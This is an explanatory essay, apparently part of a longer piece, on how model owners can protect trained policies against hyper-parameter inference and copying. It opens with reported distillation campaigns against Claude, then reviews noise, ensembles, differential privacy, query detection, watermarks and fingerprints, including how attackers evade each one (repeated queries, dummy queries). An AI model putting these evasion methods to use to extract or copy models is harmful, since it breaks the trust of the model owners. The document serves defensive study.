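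Text can also include the reasoning behind an answer, so a copy can be trained on the intermediate steps, whereas a control policy returns only an action, such as a push to the left. Anthropic says that several of the accused companies specifically sought this reasoning, and that Claude now summarises it, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade other models' answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent for a DQN policy would be to read its action values, which closed-box access normally hides.

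Agents built on language models are somewhat closer to control policies because they act through tools and respond to the results. Agentic work and tool use were among the main targets of the campaigns in both reports. But a customer who runs such an agent sees the text of every command it issues, which is far more informative than a motor force.

Inferring the training settings of a language model looks harder than inferring those of a small control policy. The illustrative attack on CartPole needed 360 reference policies, each cheap to train. An attacker is unlikely to train 360 frontier language models to find out how a learning rate affects their answers. They could save a great deal of money by using much smaller models, or by starting from one public model and varying only the final stage of reinforcement learning. But the patterns might not carry over to the target, just as Obando-Ceron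 and colleagues' best settings for short runs mostly did not suit long ones.

A company can also copy Claude's abilities without knowing Anthropic's training settings. Anthropic lists coding, data analysis, tool use and reasoning as the targeted capabilities. A competitor that can acquire these directly has less reason to find out how Anthropic trained them. The same may be true of control policies, at least when the attacker wants a working product.

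The September report describes a way that training settings could leak from the company doing the copying to the company being copied. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation code and to launch and monitor training runs. Launching a run normally means specifying its settings, so Anthropic's logs may contain SenseTime's learning rates and batch sizes in plain text.

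## Experiments on defences

The owner of a policy can try to make its behaviour reveal less about how it was trained, or prepare to prove theft afterwards. Proof of ownership may deter copying, but it does not hide training settings such as the learning rate.

The abstract of *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* mentions "potential defensive strategies" against HyperInfer, but does not name them or report any tests. Wang and Gong tested rounding a model's weights as a defence against hyper-parameter theft, though not on policies, and concluded that some algorithms need new defences. The owner of a closed-box policy releases no weights to round, so a defence has to change the policy's actions, its training or the access to it. Most tests of such defences have measured how well they prevent copying the policy or recovering the reward, not inferring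 hyper-parameters.

### Random actions

Replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones makes each action less informative. In the probing state where 90% of configuration A's policies push left and 10% of configuration B's do, one action provides 0.53 bits. If the owner replaces 10% of actions with a coin flip, the chance of a push to the left becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% for A and 14% for B, and the action provides 0.42 bits. The attacker then needs roughly a quarter more such probes to collect the same information.

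Half of the coin flips match the policy's own choice, so 5% of all actions are wrong, or 25 in a 500-step CartPole episode. A good policy can usually correct one wrong push while the pole is near upright, but the same error rate could be dangerous in a car.

An attacker who can repeat a query can remove most of the noise. If the policy itself always chooses left in some state, each query returns left 95% of the time. The majority of three answers is correct 99.3% of the time, and the majority of five is correct 99.9% of the time. Three repeats bring the split between A and B back to about 89 to 11.

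The owner could use a secret key to fix the noise for each state, so that repeating a query always returns the same answer. But the attacker could get around this by changing the pole's angle by a thousandth of a degree, which would produce new noise but almost certainly not change the policy's choice.

Behzadan and Hsu propose a less costly kind of randomness as a defence against imitation. Their policy chooses at random only among actions whose value is close to the best one:

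Q(s, a_best) − Q(s, a) ≤ Ω,

where Ω is the largest loss the owner will accept. (Their pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, which would mix the best action with the worst ones.) With Ω = 0.5, a policy that values left at 5.0 and right at 4.8 picks either at random. If it values right at 4.0, it always goes left.

Small losses can add up to reduce the return by as much as Ω/(1 − γ). For Ω = 0.5 and γ = 0.98 this is 25, half the discounted return of a perfect CartPole episode. Behzadan and Hsu did not test the idea. They say that choosing a good limit would first require a model of how an imitator's accuracy grows with the number of observations.

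This method might work better against hyper-parameter inference than uniform noise. An optimisation setting can influence which of two almost equally good actions the policy chooses without affecting the return, and the method randomises exactly those choices. However, an attacker who repeats queries could find out which actions the policy treats as nearly equal, and that may also depend on the training settings.

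### Ensembles that resist imitation

In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) draw the randomness once per episode instead of at every step. The owner trains several policies for one task and picks one at random to run each episode. An observer doesn't know which policy is acting and trains a copy on the mixture. Training the ensemble maximises

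return of the ensemble − β × return of the copy,

where β sets how much performance the owner will give up to spoil the copy.

Zhan and colleagues tested a pair of policies on a 10 by 10 grid. Each episode starts in a random cell, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent has up to 100 steps to reach a goal in the corner. The pair had an average return of −16.2, while a copy trained on a million recorded steps had an average return of −44.3. For comparison, they stopped training an ordinary pair early, when its return was −16.7, and a copy of that pair did as well as the pair itself.

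The defence is expensive, because an optimal policy needs only about 9 steps. The owner's agent takes 80% longer than necessary.

Part of that loss of performance comes from policies that stand still in some cells beside the goal, which fills the recordings with "stay" actions in places the copy has to cross. The unfinished episodes appear to be essential to the defence. If every recorded episode reached the goal, a copy that took each action in each cell as often as the recordings show would, on average, visit each cell as often as the ensemble does, and so need the same number of steps. A robot with this defence would therefore sometimes have to stop next to its goal and stay there.

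The copy in the main experiment used only the current state. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues trained ensembles against an observer that could use the episode so far to infer which policy was acting. The ensembles performed either optimally or very poorly, and in both cases the copy did nearly as well as the original. Zhan and colleagues left out adversarial imitation, the method Chen and colleagues used on CartPole, because it requires practice in the environment, which may be costly.

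The ensembles were not tested against hyper-parameter inference. If the owner trains both policies with the same learning rate, traces of that rate could appear in every episode, whichever policy is acting. But the attacker would need reference policies trained with the same unusual objective.

### Returning only actions

If a service returns action probabilities, its owner can make it return only the most likely action instead. This reduces performance only slightly when that action is a good one, but some tasks need randomness, such as games where an opponent can exploit predictable moves.

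Evidence from image classifiers suggests that this would hinder hyper-parameter inference, because Oh and colleagues predicted batch size at close to chance accuracy when the attacker saw only labels for ordinary images. It may do less to hide the training environment, since the attack in *How You Act Tells a Lot* still recovered floor plans fairly accurately from single actions.

Hiding probabilities does much less to prevent copying. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) found that it had almost no effect on how often a copied classifier agreed with the original, though it made adversarial inputs designed on the copy less likely to work on the original. The attacker also did not need the target's learning rate or number of training passes, because searching for good values gave similar or better copies. Keeping those two settings secret therefore gives little protection against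 copying, at least for classifiers.

The HyperInfer abstract describes an attacker who works from observable states and actions. If those are single actions, the attack achieved its accuracy of over 90% on CartPole with this defence already in place.

### Training in varied environments

Pan and colleagues suggest in *How You Act Tells a Lot* that policies which generalise to altered environments should leak less about their training environment, because a policy that has memorised one floor plan reveals it. A robot that can navigate any building does not need to follow the walls of the one it trained in. The main drawback is longer training, and the policy may also perform worse in the environment that matters most.

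Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a little generalisation is not enough to protect a policy, though they did not test generalisation as a defence. Their attack on the racing simulator usually identified the training surface, even though a policy could drive equally well on several surfaces.

Varying the environment does not remove the effects of the learning rate, but it could make hyper-parameter inference harder if the attacker does not know which variations the developer used, because the reference policies would then have learned from different data than the target policy. DREAM's results on image classifiers show how much accuracy an attacker can lose from such a mismatch.

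### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much a small change in private input can alter the result of training. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether it hides an agent's reward. A training algorithm M meets the standard if, for any two rewards d and d′ that differ by at most 1 in total (the square root of the summed squared differences) and any set S of possible results,

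Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance, set to 0.00001 in these experiments. With ε = 0.1, switching from one reward to the other can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the limit is a factor of 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Smaller budgets require more noise during training.

Prakash and colleagues tested eight private versions of DQN, PPO and value iteration, which calculates state values from a known environment. They used 24 grid maps and nine privacy budgets, including one with no privacy, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker knew the environment and the policy, and used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward.

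The privacy budget, ε, had no clear effect on how closely the reconstructed rewards matched the true ones. For DQN and PPO, the noise at ε = 0.105 was 150 times as large as at ε = 10, but the reconstructed rewards were no further from the true ones. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making a policy private does not make its reward private. Most of the algorithms lost a similar amount of performance, but a version of DQN that adds noise to its value function earned much lower returns than the rest.

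The lack of a trend could also mean that the reconstructions were poor at every budget, since many rewards fit the same policy. On one map, the attacker's reconstruction clearly showed a bar of obstacles, and on another it marked a dead end as rewarding. Some information evidently leaked, but the distances alone don't show how much.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to the reward. It does not hide the location of the goal, which any useful policy reveals by going there. Nor does it directly protect hyper-parameters, because it compares two rewards under the same training settings. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the added noise also hides the learning rate.

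### Detecting suspicious queries

An owner who runs a policy as an online service can look for attacks in the query records. PRADA does this for image classifiers. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. Among ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many copying attacks generate images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produces spikes at certain distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA uses a statistical test to score how well they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

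Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on two classifiers. For handwritten digits, it raised no false alarms and detected all three attacks, two within 140 queries and the third after 5,560. For traffic signs, a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when a simulated car repeatedly photographed the same sign while approaching it.

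That weakness would matter more for policies. A car's camera only sometimes produces runs of similar pictures, but in CartPole every state is close to the previous one. A detector for policies would need a different test of normal use, perhaps whether each state could plausibly follow from the last state and action. That test would detect an attacker who submits unrelated probing states, but not one who lets the policy run normally.

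Juuti and colleagues also showed that attackers can hide their queries among dummy ones. One attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies for its 1,600 real queries, and across the attacks the total number of queries rose to between 4 and 11 times the original. The extra queries make an attack harder but not impossible. Some attacks may not need to hide their queries, because Oh and colleagues inferred attributes from only 100 images, too few for PRADA to begin its test. PRADA also examines each customer separately, so an attacker could spread queries over many accounts. It cannot detect a passive observer of a robot, who sends no queries.

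PRADA doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't affect performance, but its false alarms can inconvenience customers. Juuti and colleagues tested it against attacks that copy classifiers, but not against hyper-parameter inference.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to a policy to identify it later. *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan, 2019) demonstrated one on a DQN policy for CartPole. The owner checks a suspect policy by running it in a secret trigger environment. This can expose someone who took the policy file, but a thief who trains a copy on the policy's ordinary behaviour never records its response in the trigger environment. The copies in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* lacked the watermark for this reason.

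*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* presents a watermark that an owner can detect from video of a robot. Many robot policies add random noise to each action. The owner replaces it with noise from a secret seed, concentrated in a chosen band of frequencies. Each action still has the same probabilities as before, but successive actions become slightly correlated. The detector regenerates the secret noise and measures how closely the robot's movements follow it in that band. Under idealised conditions, this score C satisfies

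C² = r / (r + 1),

where r is the power of the watermark divided by the power of all other movement and measurement noise in the band. If the two are equally strong, the score is 0.71. If the interference is nine times as strong, it is 0.32.

In simulations and on real robots, the method reliably detected the watermark from motion capture and from ordinary video. The watermark caused no measured loss of performance when the frequency band was well chosen. But the method only works if the policy acts with some randomness, and more randomness makes detection easier. An owner who deploys only the most likely action, to reveal less about training, has no noise to hide the watermark in. A copy trained by imitation would probably lose the watermark, because it would generate its own noise.

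*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict for classifiers. A model that returns only its most likely label can't carry a robust watermark without losing accuracy, so the paper uses the several most likely labels, which an owner might want to withhold.

Recent work also covers other kinds of agent. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes how the owner of a robot policy can look for a secret key using only the commands that reach the robot. The detector also tries decoy keys to put scores from different tasks on a common scale. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) keeps the watermark in a separate branch that only an authenticated request can activate, so normal tasks run as before. It reports that the owner can still recover the mark after someone repackages the agent,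 replaces some of its behaviour or cuts the recorded sequence short. A copy trained only on normal tasks would have no examples from that branch.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses quirks that the policy already has, so the owner does not have to change its training. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) searches for masks, small fixed changes added to whatever the policy observes. A good mask makes the original policy choose wrong actions but has little effect on independently trained policies. To find one, the owner needs several such policies for comparison.

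A judge then briefly adds the mask to a suspect's observations while it performs its task, and compares its actions with the original's in the same altered states. If the actions match often enough, the judge concludes that the suspect is a copy. The suspect may make mistakes during the test, which is short enough for it to complete its task without a large loss of performance.

Tekgul and Asokan tested six agents on two Atari games. Stolen copies agreed with the original on 100% of actions, and the method did not flag any independent policy as stolen. It still worked when the stolen network was trained further or had some of its weights removed. Thieves who knew how the test worked could not easily evade it without making the policy worse. A thief might instead invent a fingerprint and claim the original as their own, so the owner should register the policy and its masks with a timestamp.

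These results apply to a thief who modifies the policy's stolen weights, not to one who trains a new network on the policy's behaviour. FLARE also works only on tasks with a fixed list of actions, which excludes most robotics tasks.

FLARE's success is also indirect evidence that random seeds could obscure training settings, because its masks exploit weaknesses that differ between training runs even when the network architecture is the same.
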